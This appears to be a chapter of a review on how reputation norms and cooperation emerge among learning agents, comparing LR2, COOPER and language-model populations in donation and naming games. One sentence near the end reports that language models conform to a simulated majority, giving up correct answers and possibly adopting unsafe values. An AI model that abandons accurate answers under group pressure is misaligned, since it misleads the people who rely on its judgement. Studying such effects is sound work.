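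For simulations with T = 1.33 and S = −0.33, Ren and colleagues describe an "enduring period" in which agents haven't yet learned to rate one another properly. Refusers exploit helpers without getting a bad reputation, until only a few small clusters of helpers remain. The decline slows as the ratings improve, and an "expansion period" follows in which the groups of refusers break up and the clusters of helpers grow.

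A similar sequence can occur without learned judgement. Zhao and colleagues gave a grid of Q-learners a fixed formula for reputation, and cooperation fell almost to zero before recovering after about 100,000 steps. This happened when the temptation to refuse was close to the highest level at which cooperation could survive. The shrinking and regrowth in LR2 may therefore be due more to the grid and to the effect of reputation on rewards than to how agents learn to judge.

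The calculation also helps explain why β matters so much. If β rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an agent needs three helping neighbours instead of two, and at 0.7 it needs all four. In their appendix, Ren and colleagues report cooperation rates of 0.98, 0.82 and 0.15 for these three values at T = 1.30. Most of the other tests there have the same baseline as β = 0.6, a rate of 0.82, which leaves room for cooperation to rise or fall.

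### A little pressure to agree

The researchers varied the weight μ on disagreement from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Cooperation was highest at μ = 0.2 in all four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. At T = 1.37, the strongest temptation tested, cooperation was lowest when agreement had as much weight as the payoff comparison.

A likely reason is that the penalty encourages agreement whether or not the ratings are accurate. Agents that all rate everyone 0.5 receive no penalty, but their ratings contain no information. A small penalty can help judges agree once some of them have noticed who helps, while a large one may discourage a judge from breaking with an uninformative consensus. The agents' agreement is also not entirely spontaneous, since the most successful version rewarded them for it.

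### How much of the norm was predefined?

Ren and colleagues write that the labels "good" and "bad" have no inherent meaning at first and that the method needs no predefined norm. This is true of the rating network, which starts with no rule for what deserves a high rating. By the end of training, refusers had average reputations below 0.1 in all four games, while helpers still averaged about 0.75 in the hardest one. Ratings clearly depended on conduct, which in the simple model means J was high.

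But the reward formula fixes the value of a high rating. An agent with a positive payoff learns from a larger reward when its rating is higher, even if no other agent responds to the rating. The multiplier takes the place of D, the response of others to labels, which removes much of the circularity that makes norms hard to learn. The formula also rules out the mirror convention, in which helpers are rated 0 and refusers 1, because that convention would reduce helpers' rewards and discourage help.

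In LR2, agents have to learn whom to mark, and the environment supplies the consequences. This is nearly the opposite of the berry experiments by Köster and colleagues, where the environment supplied the marks.

The training signal for ratings also favours a particular standard. A neighbour that helps always gives the judge 1.3 more than one that refuses, whatever anyone's reputation. Comparing neighbours by payoff therefore leads towards Image Scoring. A test in the appendix supports this. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned ratings with four fixed assessment rules:

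| Source of ratings | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image Scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple Standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Shunning | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stern Judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned ratings led to almost the same cooperation rates as Image Scoring, and with only five repetitions, the small differences may be due to chance. The paper concludes that LR2 consistently outperformed the fixed rules, but Simple Standing did better at the two strongest temptations. The agents had therefore learned from their own payoffs to judge about as well as a simple rule that a designer could have written.

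The failure of Stern Judging probably has to do with the grid, where an agent must treat all its neighbours alike. An agent with both good and bad neighbours can't help the good ones and refuse the bad ones, so it breaks the rule whatever it does.

Ren and colleagues also replaced some of the agents with "adversarial" ones that learned only from the game payoff, so their reputation didn't affect their reward. In a population where everyone helps, an agent that refuses earns a game payoff of 5.2 per round at T = 1.3, while a helper earns 4. An agent therefore gains by refusing unless the multiplier reduces its reward or its neighbours stop helping. With 10% adversarial agents, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 0.82 to 0.35, and with 30% it fell to zero. The adversarial agents evidently had too little reason to help under the learned norm, and the others couldn't sustain cooperation around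 them. Cooperation had been enforced mostly by the multiplier rather than by the way agents treated one another.

### When a good reputation makes losses larger

Song and colleagues, whose own method outperformed LR2 in their tests, object that the formula can discourage the agents it should encourage. It multiplies losses as well as gains. Suppose a helper meets a single refuser and loses 0.3. With β = 0.5, the helper's reward is

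- −0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = −0.3 if its reputation is 1
- −0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = −0.15 if its reputation is 0

The helper with the better reputation loses twice as much. Song and colleagues expect such encounters to be common while a norm is still forming, which is when agents most need encouragement to help.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula never makes a loss larger than it is in the game itself, and a poor reputation only reduces it. The version Song and colleagues tested makes this problem worse because its ratings ran from −1 to 1. At β = 0.5, an agent with the lowest reputation loses nothing when others exploit it and gains nothing when they help it.

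On LR2's grid, the objection applies only to isolated helpers. The formula multiplies an agent's total payoff from its four neighbours, and at T = 1.3 and S = −0.3 a helper's total is negative only if none of them helps. With one helping neighbour, the total is 0.1, so a better reputation raises the reward. An isolated helper would earn more by refusing, whatever its reputation, so the formula may speed up the early loss of helpers but doesn't cause it. Enough helpers survived for the cooperation rate to reach 0.98.

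Ren and colleagues also tested LR2 without a grid, with agents meeting one random partner at a time. The agents cooperated 99% of the time, even though one refuser is enough to make a helper's payoff negative in this setting. This is evidence against the objection, but it is hard to interpret. With only one partner, the partner's payoff contribution always equals the average, so the comparison that trains the ratings is zero. Ren and colleagues don't explain how the agents learned to rate one another without it.

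The number of partners seems to be a more serious limitation. At T = 1.30, LR2 reached a cooperation rate of 0.97 when agents had three neighbours, but only 0.01 when they had eight. It also failed when agents met eight random partners per round, though it worked with four. With eight partners, each judge supplies only an eighth of a partner's ratings, so the dilution described in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, where LR2 learned only a constant policy, may contribute to these failures.

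### Adding reputation instead of multiplying

Designers can add reputation to the payoff, which avoids enlarging losses. Wu and Silva did this in a prisoner's dilemma where 15 agents met in random groups of five. Two agents each got 2 if both helped and 1 if both refused. If only one helped, the helper got 0 and the refuser got 3. Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, between −1 and 1, to its reward. If everyone else helps, a helper with a perfect reputation gets 2 + 1 = 3, while a refuser with the worst reputation gets 3 − 1 = 2. If everyone else refuses, a helper with a perfect reputation gets 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a refuser with a neutral reputation.

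Helping doesn't depend on first forming a cluster. The agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whereas agents without reputation consistently refused. But the designers had set a fixed rule for which acts earned a good opinion, and had also supplied the reward for following it. Still, the penalty for refusing depended on the agents' circumstances, because refusing lowered an agent's reputation only with those that had helped it. Agents that refused one another therefore kept their reputations.

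*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) also adds a social reward to the payoff, but does so to model human behavior. The reward depends on how an agent's contribution compares with the average, and its strength varies between agents to reflect differences between people.

### Norms for crossing the road

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) compared agents trained only on a task with agents whose rewards also included social norms. In their game, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing and can change speed at a small cost. Whoever crosses first earns 50 points. If they collide, the vehicle loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150.

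The researchers derived the norms from 3,456 games between human players. In successful crossings, it became clear early who would go first. One player pressed ahead while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually had priority.

They then trained two reinforcement learners. The first was rewarded for its own progress and score and for avoiding collisions. The second was also rewarded for raising both players' expected scores, and penalized if the outcome stayed uncertain for too long or if both players were equally pushy or equally hesitant. The second learner's estimated probability of collision fell to about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the first. In a tournament of ten strategies, the second learner had the highest average score and the highest combined score with its partners. The first also scored well for itself, but its partners did much worse.

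This supports the view that learners can become good at a task without adopting norms that benefit others. However, the added terms may not account for the whole difference in collisions. The researchers also raised the penalty for a high probability of collision from 0.015 to 0.030 and reduced the reward for moving forward, and either change would make an agent more careful. They also rewarded the second learner for improving two of their other measures, uncertainty and the balance between pressing ahead and yielding.

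The experiment also did not test whether task rewards could produce a norm in self-play. Each learner started from a network trained on human decisions and practised against a pool of fixed strategies, so its partners never adapted to it. Two agents that learned together might have developed their own convention about who goes first, as agents in the driving games did.

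## Agents that learn to judge from game payoffs alone

LR2 made a good reputation valuable by building it into the reward formula. Song and colleagues' method, COOPER (short for "cooperation with emergent reputation"), doesn't do this. Its agents learn both how to judge and how to act, and in self-play their only reward is what they earn in the game. The designers don't specify which conduct deserves a good opinion, and the population contains no fixed partners to learn from. COOPER is therefore the most direct test so far of whether a norm and cooperation can emerge together. Its agents cooperated more than comparable learners without reputation, but it is much less clear that a shared norm was the reason.

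### How a COOPER agent forms an opinion

Each agent keeps a private opinion of every other agent, a number between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. A social network links some of the agents, and linked agents share their opinions. In each of an episode's 50 rounds, the program pairs all ten agents at random, regardless of the network, to play a two-sided donation game.

In each round, an agent goes through four steps:

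1. Its gossip module takes in its own opinions and those of its neighbours in the network, and outputs revised opinions.
2. Its policy takes in the revised opinion of the partner, along with the neighbours' opinion of the agent itself, and chooses whether to help.
3. The two partners act and receive their payoffs.
4. Its interaction module takes in the revised opinion and what both partners did in their last two meetings. It outputs a new opinion of the partner, which the agent carries into the next round.

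The modules and the policy are neural networks. Song and colleagues train them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can change an agent's behaviour. After each episode, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = L_env + λ_ent L_ent + λ_conf L_conf

The first term is the policy-gradient loss, which depends on the game payoffs. The second encourages some randomness, so that agents keep exploring. The third, the conformity term, encourages an agent to align with existing norms. No norms exist at the start of self-play, and Song and colleagues set the term's weight, λ_conf, to zero. LR2, by contrast, worked best when it penalised judges for disagreeing.

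COOPER also gives agents a reason to judge, which the third-party judges of Anastassacos and colleagues lacked. An agent acts on its own opinions, so an uninformative opinion can lower its payoff. But nothing directly rewards an agent for giving its neighbours useful information, and the numbers they exchange have no agreed meaning. One agent may treat 0.7 as favourable while another doesn't, so each gossip module has to learn how to use what it receives.

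The designers still built in a good deal of structure. They separated gossip from first-hand experience, fixed the order in which information passes between the modules, and made agents share their opinions truthfully. They did this because an agent that learns to judge and act at the same time gets slow and noisy feedback on both.

### Joining a population that already has a norm

Before turning to self-play, Song and colleagues placed a single COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules. The fixed-rule agents raised their opinion of a partner by 0.25 when it helped and lowered it by the same amount when it refused, no matter who the partner was dealing with. They also adjusted their opinions by the average change among their neighbours.

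In one test, a COOPER agent played with agents that all refused to help anyone whose reputation was 0.5 or lower. Left to themselves, these agents would have refused one another indefinitely. The COOPER agent learned to help them until they began to help in return. Its favourable opinions then spread through gossip, and the others started helping one another too. The group as a whole earned more than it did with any of the baseline learners in COOPER's place.

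A rough calculation suggests that gossip was essential here. In most of the experiments, b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. An agent relying only on its own meetings with a partner would have to help three times, giving up 0.9 in payoff, to raise that partner's opinion of it from 0 to 0.75. Two partners meet only five or six times per episode, so even if the agent kept helping until the last meeting and then refused, it could at best recover what it had given up. To gain overall, it needed its good reputation to reach agents it had not yet helped that often.

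Another test mixed two unconditional helpers, two of the reluctant agents and five that played tit-for-tat, copying a partner's last action unless the partner's reputation was too low. The COOPER agent gave the three types different reputations. It helped the unconditional helpers slightly less than it helped the others, but didn't exploit them fully. Song and colleagues suggest it had learned that other agents would find out if it refused to help.

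These tests show that COOPER can use a reputation system that already works. They don't show that game payoffs alone are enough even for this, because in the tests with fixed partners the conformity term had a weight of 0.5.

### Learning from scratch

In self-play, all the agents are COOPER agents and none has a predefined rule. The main experiments again used a benefit of b = 0.5 and a cost of c = 0.3. This dilemma is much harder than the running example because the benefit is only 1.67 times the cost. In the simple model, where J is the effect of conduct on labels and D is the effect of labels on conduct, helping produces a net gain only if JD exceeds 0.6, compared with 0.2 when b is five times c.

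Song and colleagues tried three kinds of network. In a fully connected network, every agent hears every other agent's opinions. A small-world network has mostly local links and a few long-range ones. A scale-free network has a few hubs with many links, while most agents, the leaves, have few. Agents cooperated most on the scale-free network and least on the fully connected one. The following cooperation rates are all for scale-free networks, averaged over six training runs:

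| Condition | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, opinions start at 0 | 0.726 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |
| 10 agents, opinions start at −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 agents, opinions start at random values | 0.48 |
| 10 agents, opinions start at 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 agents that may spread false gossip | 0.47 |

The result in the first row is the clearest success. Several of the other figures are close to or below 0.5, the rate for agents that choose at random, so they mean little without a comparison to learners that lack COOPER's modules.

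For comparison, Song and colleagues gave PPO agents the same observations, network width, learning rate and incentive to explore as COOPER agents, but no reputation modules. In fully connected groups with c = 0.1, the PPO agents ended up refusing to help. Exploration alone therefore doesn't explain why COOPER agents kept helping. COOPER also outperformed LR2 in this setting. The researchers chose this milder dilemma for the LR2 comparison because LR2 performs poorly in harder ones.

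Song and colleagues also compared COOPER with two "opponent shaping" methods, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness and Advantage Alignment, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what others learn. COOPER did much better than both. They think this is probably because these methods make poor use of the reputations, which take up a large part of what the agents observe.

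Two other baselines appeared only in the tests with fixed partners: Smit and Santos's method with Stern Judging built in, and Anastassacos and colleagues' method, which relies on seeds. Song and colleagues left both out of self-play because both methods need a predefined rule for updating reputations. That is reasonable in a test of emergence, but it leaves open how far COOPER falls short of learners that are given a good rule from the start.

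The gains were smaller in the coin game, where two agents of different colours move around a 5-by-5 grid collecting coins of either colour. An agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. To cooperate, an agent has to leave coins of the other's colour alone. Ten COOPER agents on a scale-free network learned to cooperate to some extent, but Song and colleagues call the improvement moderate and suggest that agents need more information about past behaviour.

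### Why larger groups cooperated less

Song and colleagues suspect that gossip spreads too slowly in larger groups. On their scale-free networks, the average path between two agents is about 1.6 links with 10 agents, 2.5 with 30 and 3 with 60, so news of an agent's conduct takes longer to reach everyone and opinions settle more slowly.

The comparison between networks counts against this explanation. Gossip travels fastest in a fully connected group, where every agent is linked to every other, yet these groups cooperated least. Song and colleagues relate the success of scale-free networks to earlier findings that hubs can sustain cooperation. But in that earlier work the network usually determines who plays whom, while here it determines only who hears whose opinions.

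The amount of training may matter more. All three group sizes trained for 30,000 steps, but larger groups had longer episodes so that each pair still met about five times per episode. If a step is one round, 10 agents trained for 600 episodes, 30 agents for 200 and 60 agents for 100. The agents update their networks after each episode, so the larger groups may have had too few updates.

Another possibility is that a returned favour is worth less in a larger group because it comes later. Suppose an agent helps a partner, who returns the favour at their next meeting. The program discounts future payoffs by 1% per round. In a group of 10, two partners meet every nine rounds on average, so the returned favour of 0.5 is worth 0.46 when the agent first helps. In a group of 30 it is worth 0.39, and in a group of 60 only 0.31, barely more than the 0.3 the agent gave up to help. If agents were mainly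 repaying the partner in front of them, cooperation should fall as group size increases, even if gossip worked equally well in all groups.

### Starting opinions and false gossip

Cooperation also depended heavily on the opinions that agents held at the start of each episode. It was highest when opinions started at 0 and lowest when they started at 1. Opinions that start at 0 can rise or fall, but those that start at 1, the top of the scale, can only fall. Song and colleagues conjecture that starting at 1 hurts cooperation because, once every opinion has fallen a little, agents can no longer tell good partners from bad ones.

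A start at −1 gave a better result than a start at 1, and they also take this as a sign that agents tend to give helpers higher opinions. That would be the usual convention, but it conflicts with the rule they report for fully connected groups, described below. The designers chose the neutral start, which accounts for a good part of the best result.

In a preliminary experiment, cooperation fell from 0.726 to 0.47 when agents could misrepresent their opinions to their neighbours. This is evidence that gossip has an effect, since false reports would make no difference if agents ignored what they heard.

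Removing one module at a time gives further evidence. Without the gossip module, agents formed opinions only from their own meetings, and cooperation dropped considerably on the scale-free network. Without the interaction module, cooperation did not emerge at all. Song and colleagues explain that gossip is then not based on first-hand experience, so the agents exchange numbers that contain no information about anyone's conduct.

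The second result is hard to interpret because removing either module has more than one effect. The interaction module receives the record of past meetings, so removing it takes away an agent's memory of its partner as well as its ability to judge. Removing the gossip module takes away a layer of the network as well as the information from neighbours. The researchers could separate these last two effects by keeping the gossip module and feeding it randomly chosen agents' opinions about the wrong partners.

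### Helping and refusing by turns

To find out what the agents had learned, Song and colleagues looked at how an agent's last two meetings with a partner affected its probability of helping that partner. In fully connected groups, all ten agents tended to alternate between helping and refusing the same partner.

The researchers also describe the learned behaviour as a simple rule for two players. An agent helps if its opinion of the partner is above −0.3 and refuses if it is below −0.6. In between, the probability of helping rises steadily from zero to one. After each meeting, the agent changes its opinion by about 1:

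- If the agent itself helped, its opinion of the partner falls by 1.
- If the agent itself refused, its opinion of the partner rises by 1.

An agent's opinion of its partner is low if the agent has just helped and high if the agent has just refused, regardless of what the partner did. In the simple model, D is high because agents act on their opinions, but J is zero because a partner cannot earn a better opinion by helping. This is not a mirror convention either, since an agent that judged by the mirror of an ordinary norm would still respond to what its partner did.

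Suppose A and B both follow the rule and start with an opinion of 0. In the first round, both help and earn 0.2 each, and both opinions fall to −1. In the second round, both refuse and earn nothing, and both opinions return to 0. The cycle then repeats, so each agent helps half the time and earns an average of 0.1 per round, half of what it would earn if both always helped.

Pure alternation can't produce a cooperation rate of 0.726, so some agents on the scale-free network must have behaved differently. The leaves always helped unless both sides had helped in the previous meeting, in which case they helped with some probability between zero and one. If that probability were one half, two leaves would help each other in 71% of their decisions. The hubs behaved more like agents in a fully connected group.

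### Does it pay to break the rule?

Song and colleagues state that the learned policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. They support this with an example in which B refuses in the first round instead of helping.

B then earns 0.5, while A loses 0.3. Because A helped and B refused, A's opinion of B falls to −1 and B's opinion of A rises to 1. In the second round A therefore refuses and B helps, which returns both opinions to 0. B loses 0.3 and A earns 0.5. Over the two rounds B has earned 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, the same as it would have earned by following the rule.

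In the example, B breaks even by deviating this way. If agents value later payoffs slightly less than immediate ones, as they do in training, B gains a little because the 0.5 comes first.

But B only breaks even because it returns to the rule in the second round and helps A while A refuses. It has no need to do so. A alternates whatever B does, so B can refuse every time and still receive help in every other round. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives B's payoffs against an A that follows the printed rule:

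| B's behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Refuses once, then follows the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always helps | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.05 |

An agent that always refuses earns 2.5 times as much as one that follows the rule, and its partner loses an average of 0.15 per round. The printed rule is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

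Earlier theory leads to the same conclusion. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) studied strategies for the repeated donation game that depend on the previous round. They worked out which ones are "evolutionarily robust", meaning that selection favours no newcomer over them. One robust type refuses after helping a partner that refused, and helps after refusing a partner that helped. Two such players end up taking turns, so each earns (b − c)/2 on average. With COOPER's payoffs that is 0.1, the same as under COOPER's rule.

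These strategies are robust only if they are reluctant to help after a round in which both sides refused. Let p be the probability that they do. Against a partner that always refuses, such a player helps in a share p/(1 + p) of all rounds. The refuser earns b for each of these, so refusing doesn't pay as long as

bp/(1 + p) < (b − c)/2

which simplifies to the condition that Stewart and Plotkin give:

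p < (b − c)/(b + c)

For b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, p must be below 0.25. At p = 0.25, a player would help a permanent refuser in one round out of five, and the refuser would earn 0.1, no more than it could get by taking turns. COOPER's printed rule always helps after mutual refusal, so its p is 1, four times the limit.

The leaves on the scale-free network look even easier to exploit. Taken literally, their pattern is to help unless both sides helped at the last meeting. A partner that never helps would then receive help and earn 0.5 at every meeting.

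The calculation uses the printed two-player rule, which simplifies the trained agents' policy by leaving out gossip and rounding off changes in opinion. The actual policy also depends on an agent's own reputation, and agents with a better reputation are more inclined to help. Trained agents might therefore treat a permanent refuser more harshly than they would under the printed rule. But gossip would be of limited use if every agent judged by that rule, because the opinions being shared would reflect the judges' own actions rather than the refuser's.

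If refusing does pay, it is puzzling that the agents didn't learn to refuse. With 10 agents, 30,000 steps come to only 600 episodes, so they may have trained too briefly and explored too little, like the optimistic Q-learners of Geng and colleagues. Training a new learner against a frozen population of COOPER agents would settle the question.

Song and colleagues agree that the learned behaviours "are not canonical game-theoretic equilibria", but describe them as "emergent, sustainable, and computationally stable" under decentralised learning. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the policy is a Nash equilibrium. Stability is also a weaker claim than equilibrium, since a pattern can be stable in training merely because no learner has yet found a better reply.

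### One norm or several?

By Song and colleagues' definition, a reputation norm requires the assessment rules that agents learn separately to converge. They did converge in the fully connected groups, where all ten agents developed the same pattern even though each had its own networks and no reward for agreement. This is a real achievement because separate learners can easily settle on conflicting conventions.

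The scale-free groups did not have a single norm by the researchers' definition, because hubs and leaves learned different rules for updating their opinions as well as different ways of acting. Yet one of these groups had the best cooperation rate, 0.726, and the population that clearly shared a norm cooperated less. On this evidence, norms and cooperation were not closely linked, although Song and colleagues report that they emerged together.

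They reply that the difference reflects an agent's position. A hub hears from many neighbours, much like an agent in a fully connected group, while a leaf hears from few and depends more on its own experience, which they think makes it more cautious and generally more cooperative. This is plausible, and human groups also expect different conduct from people in different roles. But a norm with roles would still need agents to agree on how hubs and leaves should each behave, and the results show only that agents in different positions learned different habits.

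Even in the fully connected groups, the evidence for agreement is indirect. Different agents can use the same number to mean different things, so the researchers compared how agents acted after the same sequence of meetings. Those actions depend both on how an agent judges others and on how it acts on its judgments, so two agents could behave alike while holding quite different opinions of a third.

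Song and colleagues also drew the leading eight norms in the same form. Under these norms, an agent generally helped a partner that had helped at their last meeting and refused one that had not. Song and colleagues present COOPER's departure from this pattern as a sign of flexibility, since its agents can adapt their norms to the network. The agents may instead have missed what makes the leading eight work, since the printed rule has no penalty for refusing a good partner.

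The comparison also includes only what two agents did to each other, so it omits the leading eight's rules for judging conduct towards third parties.

### Reputation or memory of the partner

Two agents in a group of ten meet five or six times per episode, and each interaction module receives the record of their last two meetings. These are good conditions for direct reciprocity, which needs no reputation. In *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) note that direct and indirect reciprocity are intertwined, although researchers usually study them separately.

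COOPER combines both by design, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Cooperation dropped without gossip, and false gossip did harm, which suggests that information from others matters. But the researchers describe the norm that emerged only in terms of an agent's own meetings with its partner, and the rule they print needs no information from anyone else.

This rule isn't direct reciprocity in the usual sense, because an agent following it looks only at its own last action. Two agents that start with the same action will appear to reward and punish each other, because they help and refuse in the same rounds. The difference from reciprocity becomes visible only when one of them stops following the rule.

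A cleaner test would let each pair meet only once per episode, so that an agent could learn about a partner only from others. *The Reciprocity Gradient* included a similar restriction for a single learner among fixed partners, and the learner's judgements became constant in every run. COOPER's agents face a harder problem because their partners are also learning. If they still cooperated under this restriction and treated helpers better than refusers, the case for an emergent reputation system would be much stronger.

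### Gossip outside a fixed network

COOPER also depends on a stable group of truthful agents. Song (2026), in the research statement *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, lists strategic misinformation and networks that change with reputations as open problems. Song also proposes replacing the single number with several, so that agents could choose which aspects of conduct to judge. To counter false gossip, Song and colleagues suggest that each agent keep a trust score for each neighbour, based on how well the neighbour's past reports matched what the agent later saw for itself.

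Such a score would give agents another judgement to learn. It would also be hard to apply to opinions formed by the printed rule. If a neighbour reports a low opinion of B because it has just helped B, the report is truthful, but an agent that takes it as a warning about B's conduct will find that it doesn't predict how B behaves.

Wu and Silva point out that COOPER covers only two-player games and a fixed communication network. In their model, agents talk to whoever is nearby, so the network changes as they move or join new groups. Each agent replaces its opinion with the average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. Wu and Silva warn that this averaging can lead a group to agree on an inaccurate view. Their fixed assessment rules partly avoid the problem, because first-hand opinions at least start from an agent's conduct. COOPER's agents have to learn to connect opinions to conduct,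 and in the fully connected groups they appear not to have done so.

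## Populations of language-model agents

COOPER's networks start with random weights, so its agents have no built-in concept of a good reputation. Agents built on large language models start with weights already trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about fairness, gossip and punishment. In most experiments these weights then stay fixed, and the agents adapt only through the text they read, such as a record of recent meetings, messages from other agents or advice from an earlier generation. *The Reciprocity Gradient*, which uses untrained networks and a signal with no prior meaning, describes its approach as the "strict inversion" of this work.

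If such a population shares a norm, the agents may have developed it together, or each may have brought it along from training.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied populations of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. Agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last five meetings and told it to maximise its own points, but didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

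With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. The oldest model, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among 26 letters. In a version with two names, agents of one model repeated a name that had just succeeded 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time.

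The payoffs reward matching, as in the driving-side game, so it is unsurprising that some convention emerges. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes this objection, arguing that the study shows that language models can sustain a convention when the experimenter gives them a reason to, but not which conventions they would form without one.

### Letters that are not interchangeable

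Reinforcement learners on the road settled on left and right about equally often, but populations of language models favor some arbitrary options over others. When the letter A was available, populations always settled on it, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. Without A, some letters still won much more often than others, even for models whose first choices showed no significant preference.

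Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in Llama 3.1 70B, using only the names Q and M. Agents chose M in 51% of first meetings, 49% of second meetings and 56% of third meetings. The difference came from how agents responded to their own history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the names swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents without any history would not have revealed this preference.

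The bias also affects how easily a convention can change. The researchers started populations in full agreement on one name and added agents that always used the other. The share of these committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which name they promoted. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. In Llama 3.1 populations, agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. The range somewhat exaggerates the differences between models, because agents in the 2% case remembered only three meetings instead of five, which probably made their convention easier to overturn.

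For Anagnou and Salge, a norm must be one of several patterns that similar populations could reach. The naming game passes this test, but only weakly because of the bias. They also describe a 2026 follow-up by Flint and others, which used pairs of words and found that the bias grows with population size. Above a certain size, every population that agrees settles on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. (The large populations consisted of simple simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured in the language models.)

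Above the threshold, the model's training effectively determines which convention will win. Two separate populations of the same model would then pass a cross-play test, but only because training gave both the same bias.

### Agreement without reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the reward for matching. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it all the others' current choices, and asked it to choose again. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and that their prompts contained no instruction to agree or to follow the majority. *Science Advances* published a later version of the study in August 2026.

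For nine of the ten models, one formula describes the choices well. If m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, an agent picks the first option with probability

½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. With β = 0.5, an agent joins the majority 55% of the time, so the lead shrinks. With β = 1, it does so 60% of the time, and with β = 3.75, 82%. A lead therefore grows only if β is above 1.

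To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. The estimated limit is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models that scored higher on a test of knowledge and reasoning generally had higher limits, so current models may coordinate in even larger groups. The measured time to agreement for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

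These groups formed a convention, but not a norm in the sense used for reputation or sanctions, because an agent lost nothing by disagreeing and the others had no way to reward or punish it. Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for a similar case, in which models gave up correct answers to agree with a simulated group. The models reproduced a human habit without the social pressure that maintains it among people. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, mentions two follow-up preprints that suggest this habit can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

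### Names that come and go

Agents don't always converge on one option. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki without being told what to call themselves. The names contain 4,128 pieces, such as "Agent" or "Scout", of which only 256 are distinct. Newcomers mostly copied pieces from the latest 30 names, roughly in proportion to how common each piece was. For example, if a fifth of recent names contained "Scout", about a fifth of new names did too.

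Proportional copying doesn't enlarge a lead, so a popular piece can spread or fade by chance. Whether agents settle on a lasting convention therefore depends on how strongly they favour the majority, and not only on whether they copy. The proportional-copying model also describes changing fashions in people's first names.

*KoAGE* (2026), a study of Korean neologisms, tested whether groups of four agents would coin shared names. Groups of open-weight models did so in 0% to 60% of sessions. This count is generous because a label counted as shared if just two agents reported it, and the weakest models' labels were often only descriptive phrases. In mixed-model groups, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names that became shared.

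### Judgements learned from human writing

Agents in a donation game must agree on what counts as good conduct, and language models largely agree on this before they interact. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or refuses. They told the model whether it had considered the recipient good or bad, and asked it to rate the donor.

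All but one of the models generally approved of helping a good recipient and condemned refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient but varied in how they judged refusing one, which places them between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to Stern Judging. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved towards Simple Standing.

Pires and colleagues then imposed such rules on simulated populations of 100 imitators, with b set to five times c. With public labels, cooperation reached about 0.96 under rules close to Stern Judging, 0.75 under those close to Simple Standing and 0.51 under those close to Image Scoring. With private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule supported almost no cooperation, consistent with the earlier results for Stern Judging.

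Reinforcement learners start with J, the effect of conduct on labels, close to zero. Language models start with a high J towards good partners, and nearly all of them agree on which conduct is good. The scenarios show that pretraining can supply much of what COOPER's agents had to discover, but not that agents would act on these judgements.

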